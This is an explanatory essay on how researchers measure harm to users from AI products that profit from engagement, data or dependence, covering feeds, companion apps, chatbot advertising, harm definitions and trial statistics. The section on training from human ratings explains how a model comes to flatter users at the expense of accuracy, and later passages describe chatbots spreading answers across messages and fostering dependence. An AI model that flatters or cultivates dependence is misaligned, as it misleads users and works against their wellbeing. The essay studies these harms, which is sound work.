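# Measuring harm to users from AI systems that draw value from their attention, data or dependence

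## How AI products draw value from their users

Many everyday AI products earn more when people use them for longer, share more information with them, or find them hard to give up. Social media companies use machine-learning models to choose what each person sees next, and sell advertising that appears between those items. Chatbot companies sell subscriptions, and some now sell advertising too. Value extraction means gaining attention, data, money or repeat use from a product's users. The term does not imply harm, since a bakery also extracts money from customers, who get bread in return. Researchers who study harm to users try to determine whether such exchanges leave people worse off, by how much, and compared with what.

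Courts and regulators are already acting on claims that products harm users, but settlements and allegations don't measure harm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took a $10 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for a settlement with US state attorneys general over youth safety, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Character.AI, a chatbot company, faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A company may settle because a trial is risky and expensive, and a lawsuit covers only a few of a product's millions of users.

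### Three products and how they earn

A recommendation feed, like the ones on Instagram and Facebook, is an endless list of posts and videos that software orders for each person. For every post it could show, a model estimates the chance that this person will watch to the end, like, comment or share. A formula weights those estimates and adds them up, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top. What the person does next becomes training data for the next round of estimates. Engagement means recorded use of this kind, such as minutes, messages, sessions and return visits. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a system, or ranking its content, to increase engagement. Ranking by predicted clicks and viewing is close to engagement optimisation by design, although companies can include other factors in the formula, and it takes evidence to establish how much weight each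 one gets.

Meta's revenue comes almost entirely from advertisers. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) puts advertising revenue at $63.06 billion, or about 98% of the total. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown times the average price of an ad. Over the year, the number of ads rose 10% and the average price rose 14%, which together produce roughly the 26% growth that Meta reported. Users' attention mainly affects the number of ads, since longer sessions have room for more of them. Their data helps raise the price, because advertisers pay more to reach people likely to buy.

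A companion app is a chatbot product sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes these apps from other chatbots by their persistent character and continuing relationship with the user, whereas an ordinary assistant answers a question and the session ends. Character.AI is the best-documented case because it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and its chief executive had to describe its finances under oath. According to that declaration, as reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. It is unclear from the declaration whether the company took that average before or after it barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a process that began in October 2025. In August 2026, the company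 took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, which it had launched only in mid-2025.

Two hours a day is a lot of attention, but it earned the company very little. Total revenue of $5.3 million comes to about 44 cents per monthly user, or less than one cent an hour for someone who actually spent two hours there every day. The company was losing $8–9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs for companion apps rise with every conversation. A chatbot has to compute each reply afresh, whereas a feed can show one video to millions of people. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a chatbot company profits from every extra minute of use, because it sometimes loses money on that time.

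A companion app can also gain from dependence, meaning use that persists or grows even though the user enjoys it less, gains little from it or wants to stop. Someone who has built a relationship with a character over months cannot easily move it to a competitor. Character.ai's bankruptcy sale gives some idea of what such relationships are worth to a company. The buyer takes over 21 million user accounts, according to The News International. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company puts the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says accounts and chat histories move with the platform so that users can continue where they left off, but accounts of under-18s do not move. State regulators are resisting the sale, and a court hearing on it is due on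 7 and 8 December 2026.

General assistants are chatbots sold for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, enterprise sales, usage-based fees from developers and, since early 2026, advertising. By 31 August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, which is less than a dollar per weekly user. According to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026), the ads go mainly to people on the free tier and the Go subscription, who make up the great majority of users.

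OpenAI uses people's ChatGPT conversations to choose which ads to show them. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes a system that interprets what a person wants over several turns and then runs an auction among advertisers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the context of the chat into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find related ads. A language model also selects candidate ads based on the chat. This all runs separately from the system that writes the replies, and OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see private chats. Even so, the company has a reason to want its free users to chat more, since more chats create more places to show ads.

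A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same from a subscriber who chats all day as from one who chats once a week, and the heavier user costs more to serve. The company needs both to renew. Whatever their pricing, AI companies can also, where their terms allow it, use conversations to train their next models.

### Training on human ratings

A language model is first trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets it continue any passage plausibly, but doesn't make it pleasant or useful to talk to. Companies make it more pleasant and useful by training it on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

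First, the model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The company collects many thousands of these choices. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict the choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A scores one point higher. Finally, the engineers adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

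Raters judge a single reply or a short exchange as soon as they read it. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to start a business. One reply warmly encourages the user, and the other raises an awkward question about savings. The rater can tell immediately which is nicer to read, but whether the advice was good becomes clear only a year later. The training data doesn't include that outcome, or whether the user went on to sleep less, see fewer friends or stop thinking such questions through alone.

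Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply, it scores only 0.2 points higher by the formula above. In the standard mathematics, training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With β at 0.1, a model that started out flattering half the time ends up doing it 88% of the time. This is one way training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

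Sycophantic products are not inevitable. Companies can tell raters to punish flattery, hire experts, or train on tasks with checkable answers, and they do all of these to some degree. Approval also differs from engagement, since a rater who likes a short, complete answer is rewarding a conversation that ends. A company that trained on whether users came back the next day would be optimising for engagement. Training on ratings of single replies has the milder effect of favouring replies that please in the moment.

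### Parasites and mutualists

Rachael Brown, a philosopher of science at the Australian National University (ANU), and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, published "Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?" in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2025. The paper applies to consumer technology the terms biologists use for close relationships in which one party lives off another. The first half of its title alludes to an older idea in philosophy, that a notebook or a phone can be an extension of its owner's mind. Brown and Brooks respond, in a passage quoted by Downes, that what a phone does depends partly on "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it".

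An article for general readers, republished by ScienceAlert, takes its definition of a parasite from evolutionary biology: an organism that lives in close association with a host of another species and gains from it while the host loses. Head lice, for example, feed on human blood and cause itching. Gut bacteria also take nutrients from their host, but they improve digestion and immunity, so biologists call the relationship a mutualism. A relationship is therefore parasitic when one party gains from close contact and the host loses more than it gains, and mutualistic when both benefit overall.

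Relationships can shift between mutualism and parasitism, and Brown and Brooks think that the one between people and their phones has become parasitic. Phones began as mutualists, useful for keeping in touch, finding the way and looking things up. As they became close to indispensable, some of the most popular apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. This leaves open whether the parasite is the phone, the app or the company. Brown qualifies the claim in ANU's press release *Smartphones* (2025), describing users and phones as host and parasite "at least some of the time".

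Brown and Brooks's best example is the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small fish on the Great Barrier Reef that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish, which benefits both. Sometimes a wrasse cheats by taking a bite of the larger fish, which may then chase it off or stop visiting. This response discourages cheating. Brown and Brooks conclude from cases like this that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it, typically by withdrawing what the other party wants.

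They argue that phone users have trouble both recognising the features designed to keep them scrolling and putting the phone down. Companies do not announce which features serve that purpose, and stopping is hard for people who rely on their phones for memory and navigation and whose bank and government now deal with them through apps. They conclude that individual choice cannot reliably restore the balance, and they favour collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for under-age users, restrictions on addictive features and limits on the collection and sale of personal data.

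Brown and Brooks's article is useful as an account of what to look for, but it is weak evidence of harm. It lists poor sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders without estimating how much of each the phone causes, and those estimates are needed to judge the harm.

### The objection from choice

People use AI products voluntarily. Over a billion people open ChatGPT every week, and Character.AI's subscribers pay for something they could do without. An economist would take these choices as evidence that users benefit, which is a sensible presumption in most markets. Brown accepts much of this argument, stressing in ANU's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you* how much phones have helped people with disabilities and people with diabetes.

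The presumption that people benefit from the products they choose weakens in the two cases Brown and Brooks describe, when people cannot see a harm or would lose too much by leaving. Brown also works on what biologists call cultural fitness traps, in which a habit becomes so rewarding and so embedded in a society that individuals struggle to give it up even when it harms them. But the possibility of such failures does not establish that people's choices are actually misleading. "The challenge is that you feel like you're gaining something the whole time," Brown says of phone use, but people who really were gaining something would feel the same. Spending two hours a day with a companion app is consistent with the app comforting lonely people or keeping them lonely. Usage figures and asking users whether they like the product cannot distinguish these explanations, so somebody has to measure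 how people fare with and without it.

### Some statistical vocabulary

The most direct way to measure how an AI product affects its users is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Suppose 1,000 users of a companion app volunteer, and a computer picks half of them at random to give it up for four weeks. If the volunteers chose for themselves, those who quit might be the ones who were already feeling better. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from luck, so a later difference between them is due to luck or to quitting.

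At the end of the study, everyone fills in a loneliness questionnaire. The group that kept the app averages 50 points and the group that quit averages 48.5. Whether 1.5 points is a lot depends on how much people's scores vary anyway, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. If the SD is 10 points, the effect size is 0.15 SD. That would move a person of average loneliness past about 6 in every 100 people, a change that few would notice in themselves. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An average effect of 0.15 SD could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in ten shifted by 1.5 SD and the rest not at all.

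A confidence interval accounts for chance by giving a range of effects that fit the data. Researchers compute a 95% interval with a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 trials. Here the interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.27 SD, so quitting probably helped a little. With only 100 volunteers, the same estimated effect would have an interval from −0.24 to 0.54 SD, which is consistent with moderate benefit, no effect or some harm. People often report a result like that as "no effect found", when the trial was too small to tell.

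Other studies use more conversations than anyone could read, so researchers rely on a classifier, a program (often a language model) that labels each conversation as having or lacking some feature, such as flattery or talk of self-harm. Classifiers make mistakes, and when the feature is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If 100 of 100,000 conversations contain the feature, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 1,089 conversations, only 90 of them correctly.

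## Choosing a standard of harm and a baseline

Philosophers usually define harm comparatively: an event harms someone if that person would have been better off had it not happened. To apply this definition to a product, an investigator has to decide what "without the product" means and choose a baseline, which is the situation to compare with the user's actual one. Harm equals the user's wellbeing at the baseline minus their actual wellbeing, and a negative result is a benefit. Changing the baseline can therefore turn a benefit into a harm.

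Suppose a woman uses a companion app every evening, and her wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100 is 62. Without the app, she would spend the time mostly on television and other apps, and score 60. With a plainer version that had the same chatbot but no daily streaks, notifications or character begging her to stay, she would score 66. If she spent the time on the best realistic alternative, such as seeing friends, she would score 64. The app therefore raises her wellbeing by 2 points compared with not having it, but lowers it by 4 compared with the plainer version and by 2 compared with the best alternative.

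The no-product baseline suits someone deciding whether to quit, or a government considering a ban. It is also the easiest to test. In a deactivation experiment, a randomised trial, some existing users give up a product for a time, and whatever they do instead sets the baseline. The plainer-version baseline suits a designer, regulator or court that wants to know whether particular features hurt people. Testing it usually requires the company's cooperation, because somebody has to build the version without those features. The best-alternative baseline suits the woman herself, if she wonders whether her evenings are well spent. It is demanding, since few people spend any evening in the best way open to them, and a company can hardly be blamed for every hour its users could have spent better.

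Brown and Brooks's definition of a parasite also needs a baseline. With these numbers, the app counts as a mutualist when compared with no product, but as a parasite when compared with its plainer version. A company and its critics could each quote a true figure and reach opposite conclusions, so an investigator should state the baseline before seeing the results.

### Two formal definitions of harm

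Some philosophers doubt that harm has a workable definition. Bradley calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions. He thinks the comparative account has two especially serious problems. It seems to count every failure to help someone as a harm, and it seems not to count damage that would have happened anyway. Two groups of computer scientists have tried to give harm a workable definition using causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on others. These models can be used to calculate what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

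Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a default action that the investigator chooses, such as giving a patient no treatment. For each person, they subtract actual utility (how well off the person is) from utility under the default action. They count the difference as harm if it is positive and as zero otherwise:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

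Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the average effect of an action equals its average benefit minus its average harm.

This split measures harm that can be missed in an average effect. Suppose that among 100 users, 90 gain 5 points from an app and 10 lose 25. The average benefit is 4.5 and the average harm is 2.5, so the average effect is a gain of 2. An app that gave every user 2 points would have the same average effect and harm nobody. A randomised trial estimates the average effect but cannot tell these two apps apart without further assumptions, because nobody both uses and gives up the app in the same month. Richens and colleagues also let a decision-maker give harm extra weight by subtracting λ times the harm from the average effect. With λ at 1, the first app scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, worse than having no app.

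*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures how much harm was done. For each alternative, it takes the lower of the default utility and the utility that the alternative would have brought, and subtracts the actual utility. The harm is the largest of these differences, or zero if none is positive.

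In the companion-app example, the company could have withdrawn the app, leaving the woman at 60, or offered the plainer version, which would have put her at 66. If she could reasonably expect 70, the harm is 66 − 62 = 4. If she could expect 64, the harm is 64 − 62 = 2. If she could expect only 60, the app did not harm her, although the plainer version would have been better for her.

Beckers and colleagues use the default utility to distinguish harming someone from failing to help. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal facts are the same in both places, and only the reasonable expectation differs. No formula can answer the similar question of whether users can reasonably expect an app without streaks.

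The two groups disagree most clearly about a medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. With no treatment as the default, Richens and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues put the harm at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They count everyone Treatment 2 kills, including those who would have died of the disease. They also count four in five of those who die after Treatment 1, because Treatment 2 would have saved them.

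Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a doctor who wanted only to avoid harm would do nothing rather than give Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that the usual comparison for a drug in medicine is a placebo. If Treatment 1 does not cure a patient whom Treatment 2 would have cured, doctors call Treatment 1 less effective for that patient, not harmful. Richens and colleagues add that an investigator can choose another default when it suits the question better. For example, if guidelines require Treatment 1 and the doctor gives nothing, the default should be Treatment 1.

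Choosing one explicit comparison is more practical for research on AI products, because an experiment compares particular conditions and nobody can test every app a company might have built. But the choice needs a defence, as Beckers and colleagues rightly argue. A company that always compares its product with no product is like a doctor who gets credit for any treatment that is better than leaving people to die.

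Both groups also deal with damage that would have happened anyway. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. A simple comparison with what would have happened without Alice's theft implies that she did Bob no harm, since Eve would have taken the clubs. Both groups avoid this conclusion by holding fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have them. The same problem arises when a user loses an hour's sleep to one video app and would otherwise have lost it to a rival. An experiment that removes only one of the apps will find no effect on sleep. Researchers can instead ask people to give up the whole category, but this measures the category's effect without showing each company's share.

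### What it means to do well

All these calculations require a measure of wellbeing, and philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Four standards are relevant to AI products, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same person, such as a man who talks to a companion app for two hours every night.

He does well by the standard of pleasure if he feels good. A researcher could ask him about his mood several times a day and average the answers. This standard gives weight to his own experience and is fairly easy to measure. But he might feel content even if he never left his room and talked only to a chatbot. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If they would be right to refuse, a good life depends on more than how it feels.

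By the standard of choice, the man does well if he gets what he chooses, and he chooses the app every night. Economists presume that people benefit from what they choose, and this standard turns that presumption into a definition of wellbeing. It is close to circular as a test of harm, since anything people use voluntarily passes. It also ignores the possibility of wanting something strongly while liking it little.

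A stricter version counts only choices that a person endorses on reflection. The app fails this test if the man, thinking about it calmly later, would rather have stopped after half an hour than continued for two hours. Research on situational disempowerment, in which talking to an AI distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions, relies on a related idea. The weakness is that a product may also shape the reflection. After a year of reassurance from a chatbot, the man may sincerely endorse a habit he would once have regretted.

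The capacities standard, an approach associated with the economist Amartya Sen, defines harm as a loss in what a person is able to do and be. Under this standard, users are harmed if they become less able to make a friend, sit through an argument or decide something alone, even if they feel fine. The researcher has to decide which capacities count. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. Losing the ability to comfort a friend seems more serious, but the researcher needs a reason for treating the two losses differently.

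Questionnaires on mood, loneliness and life satisfaction mostly record how people feel and how they judge their own lives. They are a sensible main measure because they rely on the user's own judgment and allow comparisons between studies. They can miss a loss of skill that nobody has noticed yet, so investigators who suspect such a loss have to test for it separately.

### Why heavier use can mean lower welfare

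In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyse what happens when people's choices differ from the choices they would endorse. In their opening example, a party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest would have preferred the host to take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. Online platforms are in the host's position because they infer what people want from what people consume.

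Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a far-sighted "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The user of a feed then goes through these steps:

1. Before opening the app, system 2 forecasts the whole session and stays away if it expects a loss.
2. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average. It also costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise do with that time.
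3. After each item she remains interested with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, although they still cost her W.
4. After each item, system 1 reaches for the next one with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. She can leave only when system 1 does not.

A session therefore has a part that she wants, with an average length of 1/(1 − q) items, and a part in which she is merely hooked, with an average length of p/(1 − p). This gives

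expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants 10 items and gains 2 from each. The formulas give the following results as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

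Session length nearly triples while her welfare falls almost to zero. At 0.96 she would expect a loss of 4, so she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no gain. This would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Longer sessions can also come with higher welfare. If the platform left moreishness at zero and made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.95, she would view 20 items and her welfare would double to 40. If it raised moreishness to 0.91 instead, she would also view about 20 items, but her welfare would be about 10. The platform's records of session length would look the same in both cases.

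Engagement can also be a misleading measure of welfare when content isn't moreish. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have taught them the same thing, and a chatbot can spread an answer over five messages. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it still fails because it can observe only their behaviour.

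The model assumes that a user's system 2 has perfect foresight, so anyone who opens the app expects to gain compared with other uses of the time. At a moreishness of 0.9, the user is 11 points better off than if she had stayed away and 9 points worse off than with a version that had no pull on system 1, so she is harmed only relative to the plainer version. She would lose compared with staying away only if she underestimated how hard it is to stop, or arrived without deciding to, for instance through a video embedded on another site. The model contains no data on how moreish any real app is. To find out, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they did. They also suggest watching for sessions that get longer while fewer people visit.

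Users may be able to train the algorithm by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies this in a related model that covers chatbots as well as feeds. A user's system 2 decides whether to engage with each item, and her system 1 decides for how long. If tempting content holds her for 20 minutes and worthwhile content for 10, she has to refuse the tempting kind more than half the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by showing her the worthwhile kind. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and that the algorithm steers everyone else toward its own objective. A small deliberate signal, such as a button that requires one extra click, makes training the algorithm much easier.

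### The charge of paternalism

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the far-sighted self is the real one, which a critic can fairly question. If a woman plans on Sunday to read more but spends Monday evening chatting with her companion app, she has expressed two preferences, and a researcher who counts only the first is choosing between them. People also like to sound virtuous in surveys, and someone tired after work may want something trivial. John Stuart Mill argued that a society may coerce adults to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. On this view, researchers who tell contented users that they are being harmed are overruling people who know their own lives better than the researchers do.

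This objection is strong against banning a product for adults because its users fall short on somebody else's list of important capacities. It is much weaker against measuring harm, since a person can learn that an app lowers her score by 4 points and keep using it. It is also weak against remedies that leave the decision with the user, such as a switch that turns off autoplay. If the switch were easy to reach and almost nobody used it, that would be some evidence for the critic. The ideal host in Kleinberg and colleagues' analogy still serves chips, and they don't propose treating online content like cigarettes.

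Children are a different case, because most people accept that adults may sometimes judge what is good for them. The formal definitions allow for this. Beckers and colleagues note that one may use a parent's view of what is good for a child to decide whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream.

### Parasitism as a flow of information

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, try to detect parasitism by tracking which way information flows, without measuring wellbeing. They imagine a person doing a task that depends on her surroundings, such as driving. She can check them herself, which takes effort, or ask an AI system, which is easier but less reliable. The AI learns about her surroundings only through her.

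The more a user asks the AI, the worse she gets at checking for herself. Checking then takes more effort, so she asks the AI more often. Meanwhile the AI adapts to her outlook, and its guesses seem more and more plausible to her. She could correct them only by checking them against the world, which she now avoids. Eventually, Hu-Bolz and Stovold suggest, the person and the AI merge into an "aggregate individual", a single system that carries information from its own past into its future. They call the relationship parasitic at this stage because the AI gains information while the person loses the ability to manage without it.

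Hu-Bolz and Stovold's simulation is far simpler than this story. The user, the AI and the environment each have two possible states. The user, for example, either knows the task well or does not, and learns by trial and error how to prompt the AI. The researchers measure mutual information, which is how much the state of one party reveals about the state of the other, and transfer entropy, which is how much one party's past helps to predict the other's next state. When they gave the AI a strong influence on the user and made it slow to change, mutual information stayed high, which they interpret as the pair acting as a unit. In other runs, they gave the AI almost no influence on the user and made it depend mainly on its own previous state. Information then flowed mostly from user to AI, which they describe as parasitic behaviour.

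A one-way flow of information is poor evidence of parasitism, because it doesn't show that the host lost anything. A doctor taking a medical history receives much more information than she gives, and the patient is usually better off for it. In the runs that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call parasitic, the AI barely affects the user, so it is hard to see how it could have harmed her. In their scenario, checking the world becomes harder for the user, but they did not measure this in the simulation.

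A second model, in *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026), includes a penalty for the effort of thinking. A person's knowledge s runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty for any given effort is proportional to e^(−κs), where κ is a number the researchers choose. With κ at 1, the penalty for the same effort is about 2.7 times as large for a person who knows nothing as for a person who knows everything. In the model, people who know little therefore make little effort and tend to stay ignorant.

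The model simulates large populations of expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines, each influenced by the averages of the other groups. To create a parasitic scenario, Hu-Bolz and Stovold strengthened the machines' influence on casual users, weakened what those users learned from experts, increased the pressure to align with machines and added noise. The casual users worked hard at first, and their knowledge rose from an average of 0.07 to cluster around 0.85. Average uncertainty about the world across experts and casual users fell to about 3.10, compared with 3.36 in the mutualistic scenario (complete ignorance is 3.91). Hu-Bolz and Stovold attribute the larger fall to the casual users. Anyone looking only at these results would think the casual users were learning well.

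Hu-Bolz and Stovold argue that the machines were in fact pulling the casual users along. These users lost the normal variety in what people know, and their effort dropped to zero well before the simulation ended. When Hu-Bolz and Stovold reran the simulation without the links between people and machines, the machines' path changed more than the people's did, which suggests that the machines were taking more than they gave. Hu-Bolz and Stovold also propose a parasitism index that combines extraction (how strongly people's states feed into the machines) with reliance (the machines' share of all the influence on a person). If machines contribute 0.6 and other people 0.2, reliance is 0.75.

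The idea that dependence can look like healthy learning is plausible and important, but this simulation supports it only weakly. Under the paper's rule for updating beliefs, effort always moves people toward the truth, and machines cannot teach them anything false. The casual users in the parasitic scenario therefore end up better informed about the world. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret these users as learning only what the machines dictate, but that is not part of the rule. The index has a similar problem. It was high when the researchers let machines coordinate with one another but otherwise kept the balanced settings, even though people's beliefs hardly changed.

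Both models are simulations whose parameters the researchers chose. Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not calibrated the 2025 model with real-world data, and that fixed parameters in the 2026 model make some machines extractive from the start, so neither can show how common parasitism is among ChatGPT users. To find out whether real users are learning or only depending on the AI, an investigator would have to take it away and compare their unaided performance with that of similar people who never relied on it.

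## Deciding who is harmed and who gains

After settling on a baseline, an investigator still has to decide who the harmed party is, meaning whose losses to count. The same product can benefit some people and harm others.

Most researchers measure effects on users as they are now, because current users are easy to find and can report how they feel. Measuring the same users a few years later can reverse the result. A student who has a chatbot write her essays gets an easier term and better marks, and a four-week trial would record only those benefits. If she later has to write without help and can't, she is harmed by a choice she made when she knew less about its consequences.

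An app that does most users no harm may badly harm a vulnerable minority, such as people with a history of psychosis. Researchers often exclude these people from trials for their own safety, so those trials cannot detect harm to them. Children need to be considered separately even if a product affects them exactly as it affects adults. A parent or a school often chose the product for them, so the argument that users chose it carries less weight.

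An AI system can also harm or benefit people close to the user, who never agreed to its use. A husband may lose his wife's company every evening to an app she enjoys, or a daughter may get some rest because a chatbot keeps her lonely father talking. A trial could include these people cheaply by sending a questionnaire to one relative or friend of each participant. The widest group is non-users, including students who miss invitations because they are not on Instagram and people whose secrets a friend types into a chatbot.

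With so many parties to consider, at least one will nearly always have lost and another gained. A critic or company that picks the harmed party after seeing the data can therefore reach whichever verdict it wants, so the choice belongs in the study plan.

### Averages and subgroups

Suppose 1,000 people use an app that raises wellbeing by 0.1 SD for 900 of them and lowers it by 0.9 SD for the other 100. The gains and losses each total 90 SD, so the average effect is zero. A trial that assigned half of these people to quit would probably find no difference between the groups, and newspapers would report that the app doesn't affect wellbeing. Yet a loss of 0.9 SD takes someone from the middle of the population to the bottom fifth.

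The losses do show up in the data, because the app makes people's wellbeing more unequal. If the app's effects are unrelated to how people were doing at the start, wellbeing scores will be spread about 4% more widely among those who keep the app than among those who quit. A trial of 1,000 people is too small to detect that difference reliably.

Subgroup analysis works better when the investigator has some idea who is harmed. Suppose it is the loneliest tenth of users. The investigator measures loneliness before the trial starts, then compares keeping the app with quitting among only the loneliest 100, about 50 in each group. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −1.3 to −0.5 SD, which is clear evidence of harm. The timing of the measurement matters because people selected for becoming heavy users during the trial might differ from the rest in ways that did not result from random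 assignment.

When investigators don't know which users are harmed, it is better to name two or three subgroups in advance, with reasons, than to test many, such as every age band. Anything else that turns up is best treated as a guess to check on new people. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, so 20 independent tests of a product that affects nobody have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but this makes real harm harder to find. For a true loss of 0.5 SD in a subgroup of 100, correcting for 20 tests cuts the chance of detection from about 70% to about 30%. Investigators should also test whether the effect differs between the subgroup and everyone else, since a clear result in one group and an unclear one in another may only reflect the groups' different sizes.

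Even after the investigator identifies the 100 people who are worse off, whether the app is harmful overall depends on how harm is weighed against benefit. In the terms Richens and colleagues use, average benefit and average harm are both 0.09 SD. Someone who simply adds up wellbeing would therefore call the app neutral, but giving harm any extra weight makes it worse than no app. How much weight to give harm is a moral judgment, which readers can make for themselves if the investigator reports both numbers.

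### Products people use and would rather nobody had

Non-users are hard to study because no company has records of them. The best attempt to include them is *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), in which the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram.

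Participants first stated the smallest payment for which they would give up the app. The researchers explained that they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to people whose answers implied they would accept. A participant's answer therefore decides whether she gets the offer but not how large it is, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then described a deactivation of the whole campus, which would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. These are the average answers of people who used each app:

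| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits and everyone else stays | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The user quits after other participants have been offered money to quit | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participating students quit, including the user | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The same people who wanted $55 to leave TikTok would, on average, have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Among users, 60% would have paid something to remove TikTok from campus, and 46% to remove Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

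The value of using an app when others use it is the user's wellbeing with the app minus her wellbeing as the only person without it. If wellbeing in a world without TikTok is set at zero, the average user is at −$24 with TikTok. She wants $55 to quit alone, so she would be at −$79 if she did. Most of the apparent enjoyment of TikTok is relief from being left out. Economists usually assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, which sets the −$79 to zero and turns a loss of $24 into a gain of $55.

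Fear of missing out was also the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users gave it as their main reason. Among people who didn't use the apps, 83% would have paid to remove TikTok from campus and 56% would have paid to remove Instagram.

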